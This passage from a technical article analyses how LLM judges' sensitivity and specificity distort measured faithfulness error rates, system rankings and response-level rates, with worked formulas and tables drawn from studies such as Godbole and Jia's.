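The first term is the share of all claims that the judge wrongly rejects, and the second is the share that it wrongly accepts. For an imperfect judge, the two are equal only when

e = (1 − q1)/(2 − q0 − q1).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of supported claims (a sensitivity of 0.9, with "supported" as the positive class) and flags 70% of unsupported ones (a specificity of 0.7). If 50 of a system's 1,000 claims are unsupported, the judge flags 35 of them and 95 of the 950 supported claims, so the flag rate is 13% when the true error rate is 5%. If 250 are unsupported, it flags 175 of them and 75 supported claims. The flag rate is then 25%, which matches the error rate because the 75 supported claims it flags offset the 75 unsupported claims it misses. If 500 are unsupported, it flags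 350 of them and 50 supported claims, so the flag rate is 40% when the true error rate is 50%.

So the same judge overstates the error rate of good systems and understates that of bad ones. Lee and colleagues present the same example in terms of accuracy, where the judge's estimate matches the true value at 75%. The flag rate also understates improvement. If a developer reduced a system's error rate from 25% to 5%, four fifths of the errors would be gone, but the flag rate would fall by only about half.

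### A slope and a starting level

The formula can be rearranged as a straight line:

F = (1 − q1) + J·e.

The line starts at 1 − q1, the flag rate for a system that makes no errors. Its slope is Youden's J, so each extra point of true error adds J points to the flag rate. For the judge above, the line starts at 10% and has a slope of 0.6, so the judge's expected flag rate is between 10% and 70%, whatever system it assesses.

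*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a linear equation of the same form to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate measured by the judge. If a developer will accept at most 5% unsupported claims, the corresponding limit on the share of flagged claims is 13%.

Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it determines the slope but not the starting level. The table compares the judge above, which is lenient, with a strict one whose sensitivity and specificity are swapped. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%.

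| True error rate (%) | Flag rate, lenient judge (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7) | Flag rate, strict judge (q1 = 0.7, q0 = 0.9) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 13 | 33 |
| 25 | 25 | 45 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 75 | 55 | 75 |
| 100 | 70 | 90 |

The two lines are parallel and 20 points apart, so both judges would show the same difference between two systems. But the strict judge's share of flagged claims equals the true error rate only when that rate is 75%. For a good system, it is far from the true rate.

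### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a judge for comparing systems. The difference the judge measures between two systems' error rates is J times the true difference, because the starting level cancels out. A judge with higher balanced accuracy therefore preserves more of the true difference.

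Plain accuracy and F1 also depend on how common errors are in the labelled set, so a poor judge can score well on them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, ran the standard faithfulness metric RAGAS with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 responses, and it flagged all of them. Fifteen contained an unsupported or added claim, so its flags matched the human labels 75% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

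Collot and colleagues illustrate their argument with two judges that checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, 83 of which were violations. The flag rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable responses flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy (%) | 85 | 90 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 81 | 75 |
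| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Flag rate (%) | 19.6 | 11.6 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, while Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call Judge A the correct choice. But the true violation rate is 8.3%. Judge A's flag rate is more than twice that, while Judge B's is 3.3 points too high, so Judge B would be better for someone who planned to publish the raw flag rate.

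Judge A has almost no advantage here, even for comparing systems. Its line is steeper, but it flags more responses, which makes its flag rate noisier. The number of responses needed to detect a small difference between two systems is proportional to F(1 − F)/J². At a violation rate of 8.3%, Judge A needs about 2% fewer responses than Judge B. At 25% it needs 16% fewer, but at 3% it needs 7% more, because a low false-alarm rate can matter more than a steep slope when errors are rare.

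Balanced accuracy was the best of four measures for choosing a judge in a simulation of 100,000 cases. In each case, three judges rated five systems with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and one judge was chosen by each measure using results on a separate labelled set. The judge chosen by balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the systems best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The average loss in ranking accuracy was 0.033 with balanced accuracy, or about a third of one of the ten pairs of systems, and 0.094 with F1.

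These gaps may be smaller in practice. The simulation drew each judge's rates at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing, and developers would seldom consider those. It also gave each judge the same sensitivity and specificity for all five systems. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may be biased towards particular models, which can make its estimates wrong whichever measure was used to choose it.

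### Equal balanced accuracy, different error rates

Godbole and Jia show how far a judge's flag rate can be from the error rate. They tested five judges from 2024: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three trained MiniCheck models. The table gives their results for the interview summaries in TofuEval, where the six systems' human-labelled error rates average 19.5%. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures. The flag rate and bias are means over the six systems, and the zero-bias rate is the error rate at which the judge's false flags and missed errors would cancel out.

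| Judge | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Flag rate (%) | Bias (points) | Zero-bias rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.3 | 40.7 | 68.5 | 11.2 | −8.4 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.3 | 42.4 | 66.3 | 16.1 | −3.4 | 14 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 91.6 | 52.5 | 72.1 | 17.1 | −2.4 | 15 |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 81.7 | 55.1 | 68.4 | 25.3 | +5.8 | 29 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.9 | 62.7 | 68.8 | 32.3 | +12.8 | 40 |

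GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, but one flags 11% of the claims and the other 32%. As the formula predicts, the first three judges, whose zero-bias rates are below 19.5%, underestimate the error rate, and the other two, whose rates are higher, overestimate it.

The difference also affects whether a task looks solved. Godbole and Jia measure headroom, the room left for improvement, by the best system's error rate. On these interviews, that rate is 18.6% by the human labels, 6.3% by GPT-4-turbo's flags and 29.7% by MiniCheck-RoBERTa's. A benchmark designer might conclude from GPT-4-turbo's flags that little work remained, but would see a largely unsolved problem using MiniCheck-RoBERTa's.

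On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialist questions, the two best judges have similar balanced accuracies but very different flag rates. GPT-4-turbo accepts 68.5% of the supported claims and rejects 53.1% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60.8%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepts 53.2% and rejects 66.8%, for a balanced accuracy of 60.0%. With 22% of the claims unsupported, the formula gives flag rates of about 36% for GPT-4-turbo and 51% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. For both judges, the slope of the flag rate against the true error rate is only about 0.2, so a ten-point difference in true error would change the flag rate by about two points on average.

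A judge with lower balanced accuracy can have a flag rate closer to the true error rate. On FactCheck-GPT, where 82.7% of the claims are unsupported, GPT-4-turbo has a balanced accuracy of 80.0% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has 77.7%. Yet GPT-4-turbo's flag rate is 7.5 percentage points too low, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's is only 1.6 points too low. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly flags many of the supported claims, but there are so few of these that the false flags roughly offset the unsupported claims it misses. The two kinds of error would cancel exactly if about 79% of the claims were unsupported (its zero-bias rate), which is close to the actual 82.7%.

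A developer also can't assume that a judge's bias on one dataset will carry over to another. GPT-3.5-turbo underestimated the error rates of all six systems on TofuEval's interviews, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. On the council meetings, where the average error rate was similar, it overestimated them for all six, by an average of 13.2 points. Its sensitivity was lower on the meetings than on the interviews (77.5% against 90.3%), and its specificity was higher (72.0% against 42.4%).

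On RAGTruth, the judges mostly overestimated the error rate. Across the 24 combinations of its four parts and six systems, GPT-4-turbo's flag rate was too high in 22 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's in 23. Overestimates are expected where errors are rare, but the labels may explain part of the result. GPT-4-turbo flagged something in 40% of Mistral-7B's business descriptions, slightly above the error rate in LLM-AggreFact's labels but less than half the rate in the original corpus's labels.

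### Judges of 2026

Current judges have the same problem. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a fact-checking engine built by their company, Genstrata, on the 29,320 claims in LLM-AggreFact's test set. The engine combines the verdicts of three commercial models. One is a general frontier model, and the other two are "decision models", a type introduced in 2026 that answers closed questions with a probability instead of generating text.

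Each decision model, used alone, accepts about 89% of supported claims and rejects about 67% of unsupported ones, almost the same rates as the invented judge at the start of this section. At these rates, a system with 5% unsupported claims would have a flag rate of about 14%, and the bias would be zero at an error rate of 25%. The rates are averages over datasets, so those on any one dataset may be quite different.

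On a sample of 2,992 claims, the engine had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% and the frontier model alone had 79.6%, a difference well within the sampling error. But the engine's sensitivity (the share of supported claims it accepted) was 2.7 points higher, and its specificity (the share of unsupported claims it flagged) was 2.0 points lower. If 5% of a system's claims were unsupported, the engine's flag rate would be about 2.7 points lower than the frontier model's, which is a large gap relative to the true rate.

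Judges have barely improved on the hardest datasets. On ExpertQA, the six published systems with the highest averages on the benchmark's leaderboard score between 59.0% and 60.6%, about the same as GPT-4-turbo in 2024, so their slopes are still about 0.2. These low scores may be partly due to wrong or debatable labels, which no judge could match.

Studies of tasks other than faithfulness suggest that many judges are too lenient. *The RAT* (2026) tested judges of a search-based question-answering system and found that they accepted most successes but also many failures, so they overestimated the success rate. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Whether a judge overestimates or underestimates the violation rate still depends on how common violations are, because more violations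 give it more chances to miss one.

### When accuracy depends on the system

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for every system, its raw flag rates would be wrong but would still rank the systems correctly, given enough claims, because the flag rate would rise linearly with the true error rate. Godbole and Jia's figures for RAGTruth's everyday questions (the MARCO part) show that sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly between systems. The last column gives the flag rate that the formula predicts with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, using its average sensitivity (83.1%) and specificity (73.0%) on this dataset.

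| System | Human-labelled error rate (%) | Flagged by Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (%) | Flagged by GPT-4-turbo (%) | Predicted for GPT-4-turbo (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 17.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 18.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 20.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

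GPT-4-turbo flagged only 3.2% of GPT-4's claims, so it can have wrongly rejected at most about 3% of the supported ones. It flagged 21.0% of Llama-2-70B's claims, although only 3.6% were unsupported. It must therefore have rejected at least 18% of the supported claims, even if it caught every unsupported one. The share of unsupported claims differs between the two systems by 3 points in the human labels, but the share GPT-4-turbo flagged differs by almost 18 points.

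GPT-4-turbo may prefer text from its own family of models, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which isn't a GPT model, shows it too. Unrecorded errors in the Llama answers could account for some of it, and so could wording. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that also appear in the source. All five judges were more likely to reject supported claims that shared little wording with the source. They were also more likely to accept unsupported claims that copied much of its wording, and they caught only about half of these in summaries and long answers.

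A judge that wrongly flags paraphrased claims more often than copied ones penalises a system that paraphrases. Suppose 5% of the claims from each of two systems are unsupported, and the judge flags 70% of those. If it also flags 5% of the supported claims from the system that copies and 15% from the one that paraphrases, it flags about 8% of the first system's claims and 18% of the second's, even though the two systems are equally faithful.

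This could affect comparisons between older and newer models. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard from October 2026, where the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had 5.6%. The newer models may add more unsupported content. But they may instead paraphrase or infer more, and if Vectara's judge has the same weakness, it would wrongly reject more of their summaries. The raw rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

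### How often judges misorder systems

Godbole and Jia also tested whether judges find the same differences between systems as human annotators do. On eight datasets with six systems each, they compared the systems in pairs, using a standard test for a significant difference in error rates. They counted a pair as misordered if the difference was significant under the human labels but not under the judge's verdicts, or the reverse. On average, GPT-4-turbo misordered 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misordered 20%, although the paper's detailed tables give an average of 23% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

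Neither GPT-4-turbo nor Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ever found a significant difference in the opposite direction to the human labels, so these figures don't mean that they put a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Of the 24 pairs that GPT-4-turbo was counted as misordering, it found a difference that the human labels didn't show in 14 and missed one that they did show in 10. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the numbers were 8 and 12. Godbole and Jia write that none of the judges reversed a difference, but their tables include one reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on RAGTruth's everyday questions.

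A slope below one would cause an autorater to miss real differences. On the council meetings, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has a slope of 0.54, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to about five. It missed all five of the significant differences there.

A judge can produce a false difference between systems if its accuracy varies between them. In the interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo flagged 6.3% of one system's claims and between 11.2% and 12.7% of the others', although the human-labelled rates were nearly equal. This gap accounts for all five of GPT-4-turbo's errors on this dataset. Some other "false" differences may be real, because the human-labelled samples are small and could miss a true difference.

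The choice of measure also affects which judge looks better at ranking. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misordered slightly fewer pairs than GPT-4-turbo, but on the six datasets where Godbole and Jia computed Kendall's tau, GPT-4-turbo averaged 0.84 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 0.67. With six systems to rank, that is a little over one swapped pair per ranking for GPT-4-turbo and two or three for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Tau counts every swap equally, even between systems that are practically tied.

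Newer judges have also been tested on rankings, though in other tasks. Lee and colleagues used raw verdicts to rank six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers, and repeated this on 100 random splits, each containing 90% of the data. The verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash never reproduced the full human ranking, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 7% of splits and those of GPT-4.1 in 86%. Because the splits share most of their data, Gemini's 100 failures are closer to one independent failure than to 100. Its average tau of 0.867 is also the value for a ranking with a single pair swapped.

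In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the result of comparing two models depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the first model scored 0.10 higher than the second on questions that their sources only partly answered, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.19. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the difference was −0.02, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.08. This is weak evidence that the two judges rank the models differently, because there were only 30 questions and the first result was barely significant. But it does show that a small study with one judge could easily report a winner.

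### Finding rare errors

When errors are rare, most of a judge's flags can be wrong even if the judge is fairly accurate. For the judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, 70% of flags are correct when the true error rate is 25%. That share falls to 27% when the error rate is 5%, and to under 7% when it is 1%.

Two equally good judges also tend to flag different claims. Godbole and Jia took the claims that at least one of GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected, and measured what share both rejected. That share was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. It was lower where unsupported claims were in the minority. A developer who studied one judge's flags to understand a system's mistakes could therefore reach different conclusions with the other judge.

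The low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the judges have different standards. Suppose two judges both have q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 and make mistakes independently. The overlap is 45% if half the claims are unsupported, but only 22% if a tenth are, because a larger share of each judge's flags are then false alarms, which rarely coincide.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical consequences at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company uses 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a false statement or an ungrounded claim. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, and only 24 were correct. Each case went to all 21 judges, so nearly 8% of the roughly 52,000 verdicts were false alarms. That rate would be tolerable if failures were common, but only about one verdict in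 a thousand involved a real failure.

The company then rewrote the instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted, chose the best model for each kind of failure and, for most of the judges, required several runs to agree before raising a flag. The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were correct. The judges also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written or generated as a check. Those failures were deliberately obvious, so the result doesn't show how many subtle failures the stricter rule misses.

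The false-alarm rate can also change suddenly. When a supplier upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge, the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team found that the responses had not become worse. Anyone treating the flag rate as the error rate would have concluded that it had risen from 3% to 89%.

People also have difficulty identifying rare failures. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, asked panels of models and crowdworkers to pick out poor texts, which are increasingly rare among model outputs. Both had trouble, although the models did better overall. Panels of frontier models agreed with the developers' own judgments more than panels of cheaper models did.

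Adding judges can't recover errors that all of them miss. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether labels were valid. About 58% of the valid labels were accepted by all 14, but only 2% of the invalid ones were rejected by all 14, and 26% were rejected by none. Flagging a label whenever at least one model rejected it would therefore have missed 26% of the invalid labels and wrongly flagged about 42% of the valid ones.

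## From single claims to whole responses

Readers receive whole responses, so developers often want to know what share of responses contain an error as well as what share of claims are wrong. Under the usual standard, a response is faithful only if the source supports every claim in it. Godbole and Jia apply this rule to both the human labels and the judge's verdicts, so one rejected claim is enough to flag a response.

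The strict rule can greatly magnify a judge's bias. If a response has n claims, and each is unsupported with probability e regardless of the others, the share of unfaithful responses is

E = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Replacing e with the flag rate F gives the share of responses that the judge flags. The judge from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, flags 13% of claims when 5% are unsupported. If each response has eight claims, 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34% of responses are unfaithful, but the judge flags 1 − 0.87⁸ = 67%.

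False alarms cause most of this gap. The judge accepts all eight claims in a fully faithful response only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. It flags 87% of the unfaithful responses, but sometimes only because it rejects a supported claim. When exactly one of the eight claims is unsupported, for example, the judge rejects that claim 70% of the time but flags the response 86% of the time.

The strict rule also penalizes long responses. At a claim error rate of 5%, 19% of four-claim responses and 46% of twelve-claim responses are unfaithful. A system can therefore look worse than another only because its responses are longer.

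When errors are very common, the bias shrinks again because almost every response contains one. For one system in LFQA, annotators found 78.9% of claims unsupported and GPT-4-turbo flagged 62.7%, 16 points too low. Yet under the strict rule, all of this system's responses counted as unfaithful, both by the annotators' labels and by GPT-4-turbo's.

### When errors cluster

Errors in the same response are often related. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often followed a wrong answer with false claims that justified it, although they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, when asked separately. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), replacing the first error in an answer about an obscure subject halved the errors that followed, whether or not the replacement was true. *Why Your Deep Research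 Agent Fails?* (2026) describes similar chains of errors in research agents. These studies did not measure summaries of a supplied document, where errors may cluster less.

A judge's false alarms can cluster too. If the judge tends to reject paraphrased claims, it may wrongly reject several in a response that paraphrases throughout and none in a response that copies the source's wording.

The table shows how much this matters. In every row, each response has eight claims, 5% of all claims are unsupported and the judge flags 13% of all claims. In rows where the system's errors cluster, a tenth of the responses have four unsupported claims each and the rest have none. In rows where the false alarms cluster, the judge wrongly rejects half of the supported claims in a fifth of the responses and none in the rest.

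| System's errors | Judge's false alarms | Responses unfaithful (%) | Responses flagged (%) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | Independent | 33.7 | 67.2 | +33.5 |
| Clustered | Independent | 10.0 | 61.2 | +51.2 |
| Independent | Clustered | 33.7 | 39.8 | +6.1 |
| Clustered | Clustered | 10.0 | 27.9 | +17.9 |

The overestimate grows when the system's errors are clustered and shrinks when the judge's false alarms are. The claim-level rates are the same in all four rows, so a developer can't work out the response-level bias from them and has to measure it on whole responses.

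### The measured growth

Godbole and Jia measured this on the interview summaries in TofuEval. On average, annotators found 19.5% of claims unsupported and 40.7% of summaries unfaithful. These two rates would be consistent if each summary had about 2.4 independent claims. The table shows each judge's bias in percentage points, averaged over the six systems. The last two columns give each judge's error in estimating headroom, which is the best system's error rate (18.6% for claims and 37.5% for summaries). The averages are calculated from the published figures.

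| Judge | Bias, claims | Bias, summaries | Headroom error, claims | Headroom error, summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4-turbo | −8.4 | −16.5 | −12.3 | −18.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −3.4 | −6.9 | −4.9 | −6.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | −2.4 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −7.7 |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | +5.8 | +10.2 | +4.5 | +3.8 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | +12.8 | +24.0 | +11.2 | +21.2 |

The average bias roughly doubled for every judge. The estimate of headroom also got worse for all except MiniCheck-FlanT5.

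GPT-4-turbo's largest underestimate of a single system's error rate grew from 12.9 points for claims to 29.8 points for whole summaries. Annotators found 19.2% of the latter system's claims unsupported, the second-lowest rate of the six systems, but 49.0% of its summaries unfaithful, the highest rate. Its errors must have been spread over more summaries, perhaps because the summaries were longer. GPT-4-turbo flagged only 19.2% of the summaries, fewer than for any other system, so it ranked the system best while the human labels ranked it worst. However, each system has only about 100 summaries, so the differences between systems could be due to chance.

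Judges' overestimates can also grow from claims to responses. On RAGTruth's everyday questions, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's overestimate for Llama-2-70B was 22.6 points for claims and 28.7 for responses. Rankings were less affected. From claims to responses, GPT-4-turbo's average Kendall's tau fell slightly from 0.84 to 0.82, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rose from 0.67 to 0.78.

A judge that always rejects some harmless kind of sentence can flag every response. This is why RAGAS flagged all 20 responses in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. RAGAS counts anything the source doesn't state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on the source's figures and "I don't have that information". With a prompt written for the task, the same model's labels matched the human labels on 19 of the 20.

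A single verdict on the whole response avoids the compounding, but the judge may miss an isolated error. On AggreFact-CNN, where the judge receives the whole summary as one claim, GPT-4-turbo accepted 98% of the faithful summaries but also 71% of the unfaithful ones.

### Do human labels follow the strict rule?

People who label a whole summary at once may also miss an isolated error. *LongEval* (2023) reports that 37 of 44 papers evaluated summaries this way. Annotators agreed with each other more when they labelled small units of a summary separately than when they labelled the same summary as a whole.

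In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether such labels follow the strict rule. They hypothesized that checking every sentence is demanding, so annotators rely on an overall impression and accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported.

Five open-weight models scored each sentence separately, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. Each model's scores for a summary were combined by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum is the stricter rule, since it is 1 only if every sentence gets a 1, while the mean gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one sentence scored 0 has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The table below shows how well each correlates with the label for the whole summary. In each cell, the first figure is for the minimum and the second for the mean.

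| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

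The mean correlates better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but for only three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. On AggreFact-CNN, the gaps are about 0.02 or less. A small gap doesn't prove that the labels are strict, because in a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern even if every annotator were strict, because one false rejection turns the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean by less. Suppose summaries have three sentences, 90% of sentences are supported, and the judge misjudges 20% of all sentences. Strict labels would then correlate at 0.36 with the minimum and 0.39 with the mean.

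Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a judge could be wrong before strict labels would correlate better with the mean. The limit is 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and 50% for DiverSumm and HaluEval. They labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand and estimated that the judges were wrong about 10% to 29% of sentences, with every estimate below its limit. The samples are too small to confirm that every true error rate is below its limit. According to the paper's main text, the 95% intervals are also below the limits, but in its appendix all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN and three of the five for AggreFact-Other extend above them.

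They also looked for actual errors in summaries that were labelled faithful but contained at least one sentence that all five judges had rejected. They reviewed up to 25 of these summaries from each benchmark and checked the rejected sentences.

| Benchmark | Share of faithful-labelled summaries with such a sentence (%) | Sentences checked | Confirmed unsupported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2 | 13 | 10 (77%) |
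| AggreFact-Other | 40 | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7 | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14 | 27 | 24 (89%) |

Some of these are clear mistakes. One summary puts Barcelona six points clear, but in the source the team is six games from winning the title. Others are leftover web text, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. The source doesn't support such text, but few annotators would call it a factual error. The reviewer labeled only sentences that the judges had rejected, and so could have guessed the judges' verdicts.

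### Forgiven or overlooked

The two benchmarks with the most consistent correlations are the least suitable for testing how people label summaries. HaluEval treats existing reference summaries as faithful and uses ChatGPT to write the unfaithful ones, so its labels don't come from annotators.

AggreFact-Other consists mostly of single claims or sentences that an automatic splitter cut into two or more pieces. In the hand-labelled sample, 54% of the pieces were fragments or otherwise unclear. Only 4% of the items had both supported and unsupported pieces, and the minimum and the mean can differ only on such items. For two of the judges, the maximum, which counts a text as faithful if any piece is supported, correlated better with the labels than the mean did. Annotators are unlikely to follow that rule, so the splitting may have produced much of the pattern.

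AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm do have human labels, but many of these already follow the strict rule. For more than a third of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual errors, and any marked error made the label "unfaithful". For about half of the summaries in DiverSumm, they judged individual sentences. If a summary labelled faithful in either of these ways contains an error, the annotators probably overlooked it.

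Even careful readers overlook errors. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that annotators had labelled faithful, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. Missed errors can also make labels follow the mean, because an annotator is more likely to notice at least one error in a summary that has many. The correlations therefore don't show whether annotators forgave errors or missed them.

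Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with labels that people had given to single sentences in TofuEval and MSumBench, another summarisation dataset. They had a model split each sentence into about five smaller claims. The mean correlated better in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. In TofuEval, all five judges rejected at least one small claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled supported. A check of ten such sentences confirmed four errors. In one, a city "will provide" land for housing, while the source reports only a recommendation.

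If four in ten is typical, about 5.6% of TofuEval's supported sentences contain an error. Correcting their labels would raise the average error rate for the interviews from 19.5% to about 24%, which would increase GPT-4-turbo's underestimate and reduce MiniCheck-RoBERTa's overestimate. An estimate from ten sentences is very rough, but the possible correction is as large as many of the biases in the table above.

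### How lenient labels distort a correction

A strict judge will seem to flag too many responses whether annotators forgive errors or overlook them. In the earlier example, each response has eight independent claims and 5% of claims are unsupported. Under the strict rule, 34% of responses are unfaithful, and a perfect judge flags exactly those. If annotators reject only responses with at least two unsupported claims, they label just 6% unfaithful, and the perfect judge appears to overestimate the rate by 28 percentage points. Even if they accept only half of the responses with a single error, they label 20% unfaithful, and the judge still appears to be 14 points too high.

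A developer who adjusts the judge to match these labels makes it lenient too. In the first case, the corrected rate of unfaithful responses would be 6%, and a reader who assumed the strict rule would believe that the other 94% had no errors. The developer can't detect the problem from the calibration set, because the corrected rate agrees with its labels. It is safer to have people label each claim and then use the strict rule to compute a label for the whole response, although this doesn't catch errors that they overlook within a claim.

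Labels for whole responses can also be strict. DiverSumm counts summaries from MultiNews and QMSum as faithful only if they received the highest rating for consistency, and AggreFact-CNN applies the same rule to the summaries it takes from SummEval, an older set of rated summaries. An annotator may forgive a small error and give the summary four points out of five, but the benchmark then counts it as unfaithful.

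### True claims that give a false account

The strict rule can also be too lenient, because a response may mislead even if the source supports every claim in it. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark of such texts, called MontageLie, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

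The benchmark has 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program changed their order, and GPT-4o mini then wrote a new text that presents the changed order as the real one. The easiest versions reverse 80–90% of event pairs, and the hardest reverse 5–15%.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often a judge gives the correct summary a higher score than a false one. Guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which has GPT-4o mini check each fact separately, reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it read the whole summary at once.

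Their own method, DoveScore, checks facts separately but also compares the order of events. It scores events by multiplying the share that are supported by an order score, which is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. It then averages this event score with the share of descriptions that are supported, weighted by the numbers of events and descriptions. For a text with eight events and two descriptions, all supported but with 30% of the event pairs reversed, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76, whereas checking facts one by one gives 1. DoveScore reached 65.3%, only a point more than reading the whole summary, and was slightly worse on the hardest versions.

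Zheng and colleagues tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters and only one closed model, GPT-4o mini, so current frontier models may do much better. The false texts were also made on purpose, so the study doesn't measure how often summarisers produce such texts unprompted.

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, looked for a related fault in ordinary model output. They had GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite about 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories. A claim-by-claim check of 1,445 stories found no contradictions of the source in 562. In 34% of those 562, at least one judge found that the story distorted who was responsible for what happened. In one such story, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", while the article had said that a man allegedly raped his former partner.

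The two judges assigned to each story often disagreed about such cases, and they agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories. Across all the articles, both judges found this kind of distortion in 6.4% of the stories and 0.4% of the summaries.

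## Correcting the rate with thresholds and adjusted counts

A developer who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the share of claims it flags to the share that are unsupported. Starting from F = (1 − q1) + J·e, subtracting the starting level and dividing by the slope gives

e = (F − (1 − q1))/(q0 + q1 − 1).

Researchers call the result an adjusted count. If the judge from the earlier examples, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, flags 13% of a system's claims, the estimated error rate is (0.13 − 0.10)/0.6, or 5%.

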